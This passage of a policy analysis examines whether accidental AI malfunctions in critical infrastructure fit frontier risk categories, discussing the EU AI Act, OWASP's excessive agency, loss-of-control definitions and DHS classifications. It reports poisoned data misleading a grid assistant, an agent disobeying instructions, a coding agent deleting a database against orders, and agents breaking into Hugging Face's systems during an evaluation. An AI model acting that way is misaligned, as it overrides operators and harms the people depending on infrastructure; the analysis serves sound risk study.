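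The first half of this rule is sensible, but the second is weaker because a deterministic model can make the same error every time. The balancing model could be deterministic and still misread every such evening. Determinism would make the error easier to reproduce and investigate, but the company would still need the limiter.

Dalrymple's programme, which has about £59 million in funding, is more ambitious. Specialists would write a grid's safety requirements as mathematics, and a frontier model would help build a narrow controller and a proof that the controller meets those requirements. Separate software would check the proof before anyone used the controller. Monitoring would then check that the real grid still matched the proof's assumptions, because the proof may not hold once the grid changes. Dalrymple acknowledged in 2025 that significant work remained before anyone could use the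 method in critical infrastructure.

### The rules that already apply

The European Union's AI Act has the most demanding rules on paper. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties, as Sharma and Pursiainen summarise them, include documentation, robustness, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Providers must also design these systems so that people can oversee them, where relevant with built-in limits that the system cannot override. A limiter on the balancing model would be an example.

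The balancing model may not count as a safety component. It fits the Act's definition, which includes components whose malfunction endangers people or property. But Recital 55 describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect equipment or people and "are not necessary in order for the system to function", such as water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in data centres. A grid can't function without balancing, so the company could argue that the model is part of normal operation, although a recital carries less legal weight than the Act's articles.

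The Act's definition of a serious incident suits ordinary malfunctions much better than California's definition of catastrophic risk. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of fundamental-rights law, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The definition applies whether or not anyone intended the harm or lost control of the system. One death is enough, so the 60 deaths in the earlier example would qualify. A blackout that hurt nobody might not qualify if engineers restored power by midnight, because the disruption would have been reversible. Providers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but ten if someone has died and two if it disrupted critical infrastructure.

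An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for infrastructure systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In the United States, the most detailed advice on AI in operational technology is voluntary. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a fallback to conventional automation or manual control for any process that uses AI, and a performance threshold below which the operator switches back. They also recommend testing on separate equipment before live use. Operators should also know how many false alarms a model produces relative to real events. If the balancing model checks the grid every minute and wrongly detects an emergency once in 100,000 checks, it will produce about five false alarms a year. If real emergencies happen twice a year, most of its alarms will be false even though nearly all its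 checks are correct.

The agencies acknowledge that they have little to base their advice on. Current international AI standards mostly concern office computing, and AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that infrastructure requires. NIST has begun work on part of this gap. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, an April concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026), outlines a guide for infrastructure operators that would cover fail-safe operation, deterministic behaviour and "graceful degradation", meaning that a system gets worse gradually instead of collapsing. NIST is also revising the general framework on which the guide will build.

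The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC enforce mandatory reliability standards for the American high-voltage grid under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*. The standards focus especially on preventing cascades, in which each failed part overloads the next or feeds it false information. The briefing doesn't identify any rule written for AI, and recommends that regulators adopt its bright line for the control systems that NERC rates as high-impact. Nuclear plants have a comparable regime based on nuclear safety.

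The same briefing contains some of the best evidence against relying on sector regulators. Their rules typically bind the companies that own and operate infrastructure, but not equipment suppliers. In most of the 16 American infrastructure sectors, companies often have no federal or state regulator, only an agency that coordinates risk management, and they follow what they consider best practice. Regulation covers electricity and nuclear power unusually well, so an argument based on those sectors may not apply to a food distributor or a factory.

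Montana has a law specifically on AI-controlled infrastructure, but it requires very little. The original bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test and annually review a plan for running the facility without AI. A safety engineer would write similar requirements. Legislators removed the shutdown duty before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, though Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), which records the signing, still describes the bill as requiring shutdowns. The title of the final act, Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), mentions only a risk management policy.

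Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the operator to write that policy after it starts using the system, but sets no deadline. The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's or a standard that the law cites as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently meaning ISO/IEC 42001. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, and the section doesn't explicitly require such a plan to cover AI.

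The law applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) does not define that phrase. It excludes systems intended for narrow procedural tasks and many chatbots that give information or recommendations under an acceptable use policy. The law would probably cover the balancing model, but it might not cover a chatbot that gave an operator the same bad advice.

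### Which AI systems operators use

If the AI in control rooms is mostly narrow and purpose-built, laws on frontier models are the wrong way to regulate its mistakes. Evidence from 2025 supports that premise for AI used in direct control. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe modern controllers that run small pre-trained models for jobs such as detecting anomalies and balancing loads. Suppliers also build AI into their devices, including models that predict changes in grid frequency. TenneT's GridOptions and Swissgrid's tool for activating control energy are each designed for one job.

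General-purpose models have entered infrastructure companies through office work. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* reports that many utilities were exploring chatbots for customer service and internal engineering support. Most suppliers of industrial control systems had already added some kind of AI to their products. In one General Electric system, a plant operator can ask about a turbine using a generative tool that draws on live sensor readings, weather forecasts and company finances. A person still takes the action, but a general-purpose model's mistake can now affect what that person does.

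The boundary may shift. Sheh and Stanley expect the uses of AI in infrastructure to include agents that respond to cyber incidents autonomously. Such an agent could follow its instructions correctly but mistake an engineer's unusual login for an intruder's and cut a substation's connection to the control room. Dalrymple's proposal would also complicate the distinction, because a frontier model would help design the narrow controller.

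Nobody seems to have published a 2026 survey of which AI systems operators run, and the older evidence is patchy. In their 2024 review, Crichton and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a system was generative or an older type, and they had no way to know how many of the thousands of organisations in finance, energy and water used AI. The premise that operators use narrow models is probably right for equipment that acts on the grid today, but it is less certain for the advice operators receive. It could also become outdated without anyone outside the companies noticing.

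### A model that hundreds of firms share

The main objection is that an operator can't inspect or repair a model it rents. A grid company can take apart a relay it buys, but it may not be able to see a large model's training data or retrain the model, and the supplier may update it without explaining what changed. If hundreds of firms use the same model, one flaw could appear in many control rooms at once, which engineers call common-mode failure. An electricity regulator might notice the problem at several grid companies but wouldn't see it at water companies using the same model.

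Narayanan and Kapoor use a medical example to show how a buyer can miss a flaw. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it relied on information that would not be available when doctors needed the prediction. A hospital that saw only the validation score would have had little reason to suspect the flaw.

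The two authors concede a related weakness in their own position, which is that a company deploying AI could become so large that its eventual failure in the market would be little consolation. They give the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device. They propose avoiding such concentration, but that is well beyond what a grid regulator can do.

Defenders of the sector view can reply that operators don't need to understand a model to control what it does, and that contracts can provide some of that control. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to demand details of any AI inside a product, ask whether it can run without a constant connection to the supplier, and keep the ability to turn AI features off. In Europe, Article 25 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their component suppliers that cover the information and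 technical access the providers need. Under the same article, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This puts responsibility on whoever connected the system to the infrastructure, as the sector view recommends.

Contracts help most when the buyer is large. A national grid company may be able to insist on access to test results, but a small town's waterworks probably has to accept the standard terms. Crichton and colleagues found large differences in resources between operators, and unclear responsibility even inside companies. One participant in their workshop described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives passed to one another.

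Testing is easier for an operator to do. The grid company can keep a set of test cases from difficult evenings, including cold ones with harmless peaks in demand, and refuse any update that fails on them. It doesn't need the supplier's permission or any knowledge of how the model works, but it needs a contract that lets it keep the old version in the meantime. The tests will also only cover difficulties that someone has thought of.

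The best reply is to use a limiter that restricts what the model can do without approval, because the limiter behaves the same way whatever is inside the model and however often the supplier changes it. But each company sets its limiter for its own network. If thirty companies each allow the model to disconnect 20 megawatts without approval, and a shared error makes it do so everywhere at once, the grid loses 600 megawatts of demand even though every limiter works as designed. A grid regulator could set all the companies' limits with the combined effect in mind, but no regulator in the American arrangement that *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes could do that for electricity, water and transport together.

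Limiters also don't inform other operators of a fault. If a water company discovers that a model misreads a failing sensor, a grid company using the same model may be able to find out only from the supplier. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, but their guidance doesn't oblige a supplier to tell anyone.

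## The view that the cyber and loss-of-control categories already cover them

The second main view is that ordinary malfunctions fit well enough into the cyber and loss-of-control categories. Frontier developers already assess their models for both risks, and a developer is better placed than any single utility to notice a fault that affects many of the developer's customers. The measures that stop an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating other software) when it has been hacked or is disobeying instructions also stop it when it makes a mistake. Staff often have to act before they know which of these has happened. An agent that does damage nobody wanted has also, in some sense, escaped control.

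Nobody seems to have made this whole case in one place. Parts of it come from software security and parts from research on loss of control.

### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, includes "excessive agency" in its top ten for applications built on large language models. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that allows damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause could be a hallucination or a prompt injection, an attack that manipulates a model through the text it reads. So security specialists already put errors and attacks under one heading.

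The weakness arises when an agent has more functions or permissions than it needs, or too much freedom to act without approval. Several of OWASP's remedies don't depend on why the agent issued a command. One is least privilege, under which an agent that only needs to read the positions of circuit breakers should have an account that can't open or close them. Others are human approval of high-impact actions and independent checks on each command, much like the limiter on the balancing model.

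OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits, which reduce the damage without preventing it. Suppose disconnecting a substation takes six breaker operations, and the utility limits the agent to one every ten minutes. The agent then needs 50 minutes instead of a few seconds, and anyone who notices the first operation has time to stop the rest. The limit works equally well against a hacker and a misread sensor. It would also slow the agent in real emergencies, so the utility would need other equipment to handle them.

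Mark Bailey, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, applies similar reasoning to infrastructure in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*. He imagines a grid AI that cuts off power to a region when it encounters unfamiliar conditions, such as an unprecedented heatwave or false data from a cyberattack. He treats both cases as part of the "control problem" of keeping AI safe, reliable and aligned with human intentions, and recommends manual overrides, independent monitoring and fallback procedures for both. His opinion piece offers no data, but safety engineers recommend similar measures.

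The most detailed support for this view comes from *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on frontier AI in infrastructure by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *SoK* describes "bounded deployment", in which designers limit an AI system's authority, its connections and how far its mistakes can spread. In its main example, an attacker corrupts a source that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator accepts it under time pressure. Other tools then reuse the bad information.

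Thapa and colleagues argue that the usual security labels, such as data poisoning or supply-chain compromise, each describe part of this event but don't explain how it became a system-wide problem. They explain it through factors including hurried operators, shared data and unclear responsibility between the utility and its supplier. These factors would cause the same trouble if the source had merely been out of date, but their review covers only security risks, so it doesn't test that comparison.

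The cause matters even less in the first hours. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that frontier developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate and investigate the root cause later. Ortega bases the proposal on American practice in aviation, nuclear power and biological research.

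The EU's reporting deadlines partly work this way too. BCLP gives the deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach as five days, compared with two days for infrastructure disruption. To meet the shorter deadline, a developer has to know that its model led to the disruption, but doesn't have to know whether an attacker was involved.

### One disconnected substation, four causes

A hypothetical case shows how far this argument holds. A utility uses an AI agent to help run its substations. On a hot afternoon, the agent opens the breakers at one substation although the transformer there has no fault, and 8,000 homes lose power.

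Perhaps an intruder changed the transformer's temperature in the utility's records from 80 to 140 degrees Celsius, and the agent disconnected the substation to save the transformer. Or perhaps the readings were correct, but an engineer had told the agent to leave the substation connected until the evening, and the agent disconnected it anyway.

The agent could also have misread a working sensor. The sensor reports in Fahrenheit and sent a reading of 176, which is 80 degrees Celsius and normal for a heavily loaded transformer in hot weather. The agent took the number as Celsius and concluded that the transformer was about to burn.

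Finally, the utility may have wanted the agent only to draft switching plans but given it an account that could operate breakers. An engineer who wanted a plan asked it to "prepare the substation for maintenance", and the agent opened the breakers.

| Cause | Category | Evidence that would show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Security failure, though an awkward fit for a cyber category about AI that attacks others | The sensor's own memory holds 80, the agent's copy holds 140, and the logs contain an unfamiliar login | Remove the intruder, restore clean data and make readings harder to alter unnoticed |
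| Disregarded instruction | Loss of control, but only on broad definitions | The instruction reached the agent before it acted, and the agent disobeys again when engineers replay the afternoon in a simulator | The developer retrains or replaces the model, and the utility blocks the command in the meantime |
| Misread sensor | Ordinary malfunction | A handheld thermometer agrees with the sensor, nobody altered the data, and the agent's log treats 176 as Celsius | Label the units, compare readings with a second sensor and test the agent on every type of sensor in use |
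| Permissions set too wide | Ordinary malfunction caused by a wrong setting, which OWASP would class as a security weakness | The account can operate breakers, but the agent's written job covers only drafting plans | Remove the permission and check the accounts of other agents |

The remedies overlap most in the first few minutes. Whatever the cause, staff should remove the agent's control of the breakers, save its logs and send someone to check the transformer. Rate limits would also have helped in all four cases.

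Requiring approval beforehand would have helped less evenly across the cases. An operator asked to approve the disconnection might have recognised 176 as a Fahrenheit reading, and the engineer who only wanted a plan would have refused. But if an intruder had changed the records, the operator would probably have seen the same false reading of 140 degrees as the agent and approved the disconnection.

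The right response also depends on the cause sooner than the argument suggests. If an intruder is in the network, staff can't trust the readings on their screens, and operating the breakers by hand through the same network may be unsafe. If the agent confused two units, staff can trust the readings, and the power can return as soon as someone has checked the transformer. A cautious utility would assume there was an intruder until it had evidence otherwise, so customers would wait longer for power in the three cases without one.

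After that, the remedies have little in common. If the utility mistook the Fahrenheit error for an attack, it would change its passwords, find no intruder and put the agent back to work. The agent would then disconnect the substation again on the next hot day. Training the agent to be more obedient would not help either, because it hadn't disobeyed anyone. Shared safeguards are a good reason to have a single emergency plan, but a weaker reason to put all four causes in one category, because preventing a repeat requires knowing which cause was responsible.

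### Narrow and broad definitions of losing control

Whether an agent that causes unwanted damage has escaped control depends on the definition of loss of control, and researchers do not agree on one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who considers the term "poorly defined to date".

The narrowest widely used definition of loss of control, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it on the grounds that catastrophic cases merit different treatment and urgency from lesser ones. None of the four substation cases would meet this definition, because in each of them someone can switch the agent off.

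The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control in a way that depends less on how hard recovery is. Its definition, quoted in *Signals in the Noise*, requires an AI system to depart so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent or limit the unwanted outcome, or return the system to a safe state. The agent that misread the sensor was authorised to disconnect an overheating transformer, so it never departed from its constraints.

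The EU's definition of loss of control is harder to apply. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of its Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's web copy, defines the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The utility told its agent to protect transformers and the agent caused a needless blackout, so a lawyer could argue that the utility was unable to direct it reliably.

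The rest of the chapter makes that reading less likely. The drafters say that loss of control may emerge from causes such as misalignment, deception and power-seeking, and they don't mention error there. The Code's list of risk sources has separate items for poor reliability and misalignment with human intent. The drafters apparently saw unreliability and misalignment as separate problems, although they don't present either list as complete.

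Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a broader definition of loss of control in a 2025 bill on evaluating AI risks. It includes systems that act contrary to their instructions, operate beyond their intended scope, or behave "in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The first two clauses could cover the disregarded instruction and the agent that was only supposed to write plans. The misread sensor fits best under the third, but a power cut to 8,000 homes is too small to count as harm to humanity.

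#### Apollo Research's three degrees

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) try to settle the matter by grading events. They work at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Two of the 12 involved disruption of critical infrastructure. They then ranked the 12 by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

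Their lowest degree is Deviation, in which an AI system does limited harm that people can easily contain. Bounded Loss of Control covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and Strict Loss of Control covers permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction. The boundary between the first two is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, and Stix and colleagues don't count anything below it as loss of control. In a real example they give, a coding agent deleted an entire production database after being told not to change anything. This was only a Deviation, so under their scheme ignoring an instruction counts as loss of control only if the consequences are very large.

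Among specialists in loss of control, Stix and colleagues have given the best support to the view that the category includes plain error. They think that loss of control can start with misalignment or with "pure malfunction", in which they include reliability failures, once a highly capable system has enough access to do serious harm. They argue that pure malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved misalignment. A mistake by such a system could therefore count as Bounded Loss of Control if it caused $2 billion of damage and was hard to contain, whereas deliberate disobedience that cost $1 million could not.

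The scheme's $1.4 billion threshold is a weakness when applied to blackouts. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which set a threshold of $1 billion for cyberattacks on data, and is adjusted for inflation. The same assessment set a threshold of only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which are more comparable to blackouts. A blackout costing $500 million is a Deviation under the threshold that Stix and colleagues chose, but it would exceed the threshold for physical infrastructure.

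The second weakness is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because the scenarios contained little detail about persistence. A very expensive error would therefore appear persistent even if the operator corrected it within a minute. They acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect measure. Their written definition of persistence is better, because it includes how hard it is to stop the harmful process as well as the AI. A blackout that kept spreading after someone had switched off the agent would rightly score highly under that definition.

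#### Control over the outcome

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest definition of loss of control. It defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a utility could lose control of its electricity supply even if it could stop its AI agent at any time. The agent could cause this by disrupting the supply, without gaining any control itself.

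Chin and colleagues describe a control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and people can lose control when any part of the loop fails. On this definition, all four substation cases could count as loss of control, at least at a low level, because the utility can lose control of one substation while keeping control of the grid.

A storm or a broken relay could also stop the utility from achieving the same goal. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, as they define it, has long been possible. Their definition could help a utility find weak points in its operations, but on a frontier risk list it would cover a large share of all infrastructure failures, including many that involve no AI.

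The table applies these definitions to the misread sensor, first as it happened and then with much larger consequences.

| Definition | 8,000 homes lose power for an hour | The same error starts a $2 billion blackout that is hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No, if people can still switch the agent off |
| Institute for Security and Technology | No | Probably not, because the agent kept to its authorised constraints |
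| EU Code of Practice | Only on a very literal reading of "reliably direct" | Arguable |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Probably not | Possibly, as unpredictable and harmful behaviour |
| Stix and colleagues | No, it is at most a Deviation | Yes, probably as Bounded Loss of Control |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, at the level of the substation | Yes |

Some events clearly fit the existing categories. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, which was both an intrusion and an action nobody had authorised.

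### An obedient agent that is wrong

The main objection to this view is that developers design their tests around the risks on their lists, and tests for these two categories can miss a malfunction. A security tester tries to trick the agent with hidden instructions or false data, and a control tester checks whether it deceives people or resists being shut down. The agent that confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius could pass all of these tests and still disconnect a healthy substation. It ignores the hidden instructions, stops when told to and openly reports that the transformer is at 176 degrees.

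*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies an engineering method of hazard analysis to AI and includes this problem among its general scenarios. An overseer observes the system accurately, but the overseer's idea of a threat doesn't include the harm that occurs. The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 specific scenarios and condense them into about 30 general ones, so the analysis shows that such a failure is plausible but not how often it happens. In another general scenario, an overseer stops checking a system because it has performed well in the past. This supports the shared-safeguards argument, because the lapse would let through a hacked agent as easily as a mistaken one.

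Descriptions of the control problem can also leave out error. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* divides the crisis into malicious people who use AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure, and models that deceive their makers and try to "go rogue". Neither category includes an AI system that misreads a thermometer.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more explicit, and separates mistakes from misuse and misalignment. In its example of a mistake, which is very close to the substation case, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. The researchers argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce such risks because there is no adversary. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be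 much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and concentrate their strategy on those two. So at least one leading developer doesn't intend its work on misuse and misalignment to cover mistakes.

People who hold the second view can reply that developers could add reliability tests to either category. Bailey already recommends something like this for security. He wants "red-team" exercises, in which testers try to make a system fail, to include rare events as well as adversarial data. A team could give the agent readings from 20 types of sensor in mixed units and count how often it disconnected healthy equipment. This could count as a security test of robustness or as a control test of whether people can reliably direct the agent.

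Such tests would fit within the EU Code. It lists poor reliability as a possible source of risk and recognises that developers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what other software customers might build a model into. A developer that sells to utilities can foresee that its model will receive sensor readings.

Ortega defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. If the developer claims only that the model can't help hackers or evade control, the substation blackout doesn't weaken the case, and the developer has nothing to report. If the developer adds a claim that the model won't disconnect healthy equipment, the same blackout becomes an incident. Ortega doesn't specify which threats the case should cover, but he intends the regime only for extreme ones,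 so a claim about mistakes would have to concern much larger blackouts than this one.

The reply is reasonable, but it means that the two categories don't cover ordinary malfunctions until someone changes the tests. Writing the new tests would also take different knowledge. A utility engineer would know that some transformer sensors report in Fahrenheit, but a specialist in finding software vulnerabilities might not. If reliability tests shared a budget with tests for hacking and deception, a developer could easily drop the reliability tests first, especially if the law didn't mention them.

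Broadening the definition of loss of control has another drawback. Stix and colleagues worry that a vague definition encourages people to "cry wolf" over lesser events. If every utility reported its misread sensors as loss of control, the agency receiving the reports would have to search them for the rare case in which an AI system was resisting its operators.

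## The view that these accidents need a category of their own

The remaining main view is that ordinary malfunctions should have their own entry on frontier risk lists. Several classifications of AI risk already include such an entry, but none legally obliges frontier developers to assess the risk.

The best argument for a separate category is that developers testing a model for hacking or weapon-building skill worry about high scores, whereas the concern in a control room is a model that scores too low. The remedies also differ, because screening out malicious customers does not prevent accidents at a well-meaning grid company.

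Lists also influence where developers spend their effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that legislation uses company safety frameworks as a point of reference. The companies largely agree on what those frameworks should contain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes an emerging consensus on three subjects in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The report mentions critical infrastructure as a possible target for attackers. If companies leave a risk out of their frameworks, legislators who borrow from those frameworks may leave it out too, and the companies then have no legal reason to add it. California's law, for example, does not require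 any developer to assess the risk of the 60 deaths described earlier.

General standards for managing AI risk may not fill the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by researchers at Oxford, MIT and other institutions, notes that standards bodies developed most of them for narrow AI systems, before frontier AI existed. An engineer can assess a purpose-built balancing model against its one job, but with a general-purpose model, somebody has to decide which of its many uses to test.

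### Classifications that already separate accidents

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has the clearest official version. Its cyber-security agency, CISA, sorted AI risks to infrastructure into three categories in December 2023, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, reproduces the definitions:

- **Attacks using AI.** Someone uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical or cyberattack on infrastructure.
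- **Attacks targeting AI systems.** Someone manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure so that it does harm.
- **Failures in AI design and implementation.** Deficiencies in how people plan, build or run an AI system cause "malfunctions or unintended behavior harmful to critical infrastructure".

DHS used the same categories in its safety guidelines of April 2024. The guidelines' examples of design failures include brittleness, poor maintenance and relying on AI too much or too little, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*.

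This scheme sorts the three versions of the cold-evening blackout differently from a frontier risk list. If an intruder fed the model false readings, the blackout counts as an attack on an AI system, which has its own category. If the model misjudged accurate readings, the blackout counts as a design failure. It probably also counts as a design failure if the model disobeyed an order to leave customers connected, because the scheme has no category for loss of control and disobedience is a kind of unintended behaviour. This suits a grid company, which wants to know whether to look for an intruder or a fault. It suits a frontier developer less well, because a model that ignores orders may point to dangers well beyond one grid.

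On 14 November 2024, DHS included the categories in a broader framework, which the law firm Alston & Bird describes as a set of voluntary recommendations. The framework assigns responsibilities to five groups, including AI developers and companies that provide computing power. Alejandro Mayorkas, then homeland security secretary, left it to companies to adopt them, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

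The categories came with a legal duty for a time, but it applied to government agencies. A presidential order of October 2023 required the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess its AI risks every year, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. GAO reviewed the first 17 assessments. All identified uses of AI in the sector, but only one estimated how likely any of the risks were. None fully evaluated the level of risk, which requires estimating both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Without that, the agencies couldn't say whether a malfunction was a serious danger in their sector, even though they had a category for malfunctions.

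The most detailed account of the accidents themselves is *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), an older brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It divides AI failures into three types. In a robustness failure, unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something slightly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people can't adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

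Two of their invented scenarios involve the same power company, whose software starts and stops generating stations according to expected profit. In the first, an engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of electricity into a public feed. The engineer corrects the mistake within seconds, but the software has already shut down several large stations, and the region blacks out. The company then installs a new version that discards obviously false data. During a record heatwave a few months later, the software keeps changing the stations' output to profit from high prices. It has no information about wear on the equipment. In the fifth week dozens of turbines fail, and the blackouts return.

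The repair after the first accident was sensible, but it couldn't have prevented the second, in which all the data was correct. A category for malfunctions would therefore need several kinds of test, and a developer that tested only for bad data would miss the failure during the heatwave.

Arnold and Toner give weaker support for treating accidents as a separate category. They sort events by how the AI fails, and some of those failures belong under cyberattack or loss of control on a frontier risk list. In one of their robustness failures, insurgents paint school buses so that an air force's targeting software identifies the buses as enemy vehicles. Their discussion of assurance includes systems that learn to resist human control.

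The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research database of risks collected from earlier classifications, has a more precise entry, "lack of capability or robustness". This entry is separate from those on dangerous capabilities and on AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, but it creates no duties for anyone.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, comes closest to what supporters of this view want, because it is about frontier models and names infrastructure accidents. AI45Lab's web page for the project lists four risk domains: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Accident risks arise from "operational failures, model misjudgments, or improper human operation" of AI in safety-critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off a catastrophic cascade. This category goes beyond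 ordinary malfunction by including human mistakes in operating a working system, but its focus on catastrophe means that a one-hour power cut to 8,000 homes would hardly count. The framework is guidance and has no legal force.

Shanghai AI Lab's own tests have left accidents out. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models in seven areas, such as cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. These areas belong to three of the four domains, and the fourth is accidents. An update with the same title by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) covers five areas and also leaves out accidents.

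One possible reason is that Shanghai AI Lab examines each threat by its deployment environment, its source and the capability that would make the harm possible. In the cold evening example, the environment is a control room and the source is a model's misjudgement. The capability is harder to identify, because the harm comes from something the model can't do.

A critic could use both cases to argue that a longer list of risks dilutes attention. American agencies named design failures without estimating how likely they were, and a Chinese laboratory named accidents but tested for other risks. Because specialists' time is limited, a developer that also had to study power grids might assess weapons risks less carefully.

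The American example is not very good evidence for this. Missing likelihoods were a general problem in the assessments. GAO attributed much of the problem to incomplete guidance from DHS, and the agencies noted that they had only 90 days. More time and a better method would have helped with attacks as much as malfunctions. The Chinese example is stronger evidence, because that laboratory had a method and chose other subjects. It suggests that listing a risk achieves little unless there is also a test for it and a rule about who has to run the test.

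### A sample entry for a model that advises grid operators

Suppose a frontier developer sells a general-purpose model to grid companies, whose operators ask it what to do when the grid looks unstable. The model can't operate any equipment itself. An entry for ordinary malfunctions might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Part | What the entry would require |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer promotes or sells the model for operating critical infrastructure, or learns that operators use it that way |
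| Test | The model advises on 3,000 harmless situations and 3,000 emergencies in a simulator, and human operators take part in a separate trial |
| Threshold | Fewer than one harmful recommendation per 1,000 situations of each kind |
| Safeguard | A model that misses the threshold may not advise on live equipment, and the developer repeats the test before each update |
| Incident report | The developer reports harmful advice that an operator followed, and near misses that could have cut off more than 10,000 homes |

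#### When the duty begins

Developers could object that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. A water company might ask a public chatbot about a failing pump without telling anyone. This is a good reason not to require a test for every imaginable use. The trigger in the table doesn't require that, because it depends on what the developer advertises, sells or finds out.

Some uses are also easy to foresee. The US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*, a page about one of its research programmes, describes AI as integral to how the American energy sector plans, operates and monitors infrastructure. OpenAI's usage policy has a rule on automating high-stakes infrastructure decisions, so at least one developer has thought about customers who might use AI this way. Developers who test whether their models would help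 with biological weapons also do so without first identifying who would ask for that help.

The trigger would still miss some cases. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may never learn that a utility is running it. A developer could also avoid the duty by not asking what its customers do, unless the law treated it as knowing when there were obvious signs, such as a large contract with a grid company.

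#### Whether the test is feasible

In each simulated situation, the model would receive readings, a weather forecast and a map of the network, and recommend an action. Grid engineers would already have worked out which actions are safe. Some situations would contain faulty inputs, like the simulated data in Arnold and Toner's first blackout. Others would contain correct data and a badly chosen goal, such as a request to maximise profit in a heatwave.

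The test needs both harmless situations and emergencies because otherwise a model could pass by always giving the same answer. A model that never recommended disconnecting customers would answer correctly in the cold-evening case but would also let a failing grid collapse.

The figure of 3,000 situations is calculated from the threshold in the same way as the 30,000 years of operation in the safety-engineering example. If the model makes no harmful recommendations in 3,000 independent situations, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If it makes one, the developer needs about 4,700 situations for the same confidence.

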